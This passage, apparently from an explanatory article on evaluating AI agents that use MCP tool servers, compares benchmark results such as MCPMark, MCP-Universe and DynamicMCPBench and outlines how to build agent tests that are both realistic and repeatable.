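The first four rows describe models from 2025, and current models would almost certainly score higher. Wu and colleagues presented MCPMark at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026 with GPT-5 still in first place. For MCP-Universe, a more recent score appears on the benchmark-tracking site LLM Stats, whose page *MCP-Universe* listed one model in June 2026, DeepSeek-V3.2, with a self-reported 45.9%. That is 2.2 points above GPT-5's 43.7%, too small a difference on 231 tasks to show any improvement.

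DynamicMCPBench tested models from 2026, but its only entries from OpenAI and Anthropic were smaller ones, GPT-5.4 mini (25.7%) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (41.1%). The 51.2% is therefore not an upper limit for current agents. The paper's finding that longer tasks are harder is probably more durable. The average score fell from 39% on tasks with one or two dependent steps to 13% on those with five or more.

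### Which test answers which question

A company that wants to use an agent may have several questions, and these methods suit different ones:

| Question | Suitable test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Does the agent find information that is correct today? | Live servers with a fresh reference answer | The reference can fail too |
| Does it leave accounts in the right state? | Prepared data and a state check | The check may miss side effects or reject a valid result |
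| Is a new model better than the old one? | A replay or a copy that resets | A replay can fail a valid new route |
| Does it cope with outages and changed tools? | Repeated live runs | One model may meet more faults than another |

The scores above don't measure how well an agent finds tools in a large collection, because the harness always offers the tools that the task needs. When DynamicMCPBench instead used a search program to choose eight tools from a catalogue of 1,168, four models' single-run scores fell by 16 to 23 points. In its search tests, only one of 1,905 attempts succeeded when the search had missed a necessary tool. A company with a large catalogue should therefore test its search program together with the model.

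It should also test the product it intends to use. Luo and colleagues ran Claude 4 Sonnet in the coding product Cursor and in a simple ReAct harness. On web-search tasks, the model succeeded 7% of the time in Cursor and 22% in the ReAct harness. They suggest that Cursor may have relied on its own tools instead of the benchmark's servers.

### Making a test both realistic and repeatable

A test can include the faults of a live service and still be repeatable if the researchers decide when the faults occur. For the Lisbon booking, they could:

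1. Record how the real booking server behaves, including its errors, and build a copy with a known set of tours and accounts.
2. Plan faults that every model will meet at the same point, such as a lost reply after a successful booking.
3. Inspect the whole account after the run, including the parts that the agent should have left alone.
4. Compare the agent's final message with the account, using a model judge if the wording can vary.
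5. Reset the copy and repeat the task several times.
6. Run a smaller set of tasks on the real server at regular intervals, and update the copy if agents start to behave differently there.

The parts of this plan already exist separately. MCPMark resets its data, MCP-Persona builds copies from recorded calls, and ParaAgent's simulator adds network errors. The MirrorAPI paper compares agents' scores on real and simulated services, much as the last step requires.

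The researchers would also have to publish the versions of the servers, client and judge, and rerun older models when any of these changed. Scale AI rescored every model on its leaderboard when it revised MCP-Atlas, so the entries stayed comparable.

The main obstacle is the amount of work. Each Toolathlon task took four to six hours to build and about five more for every round of checking, so building 108 tasks and checking each once would take roughly 1,000 hours. Live runs would add to this, and a small sample of them could reveal only large differences between the copy and the real server.
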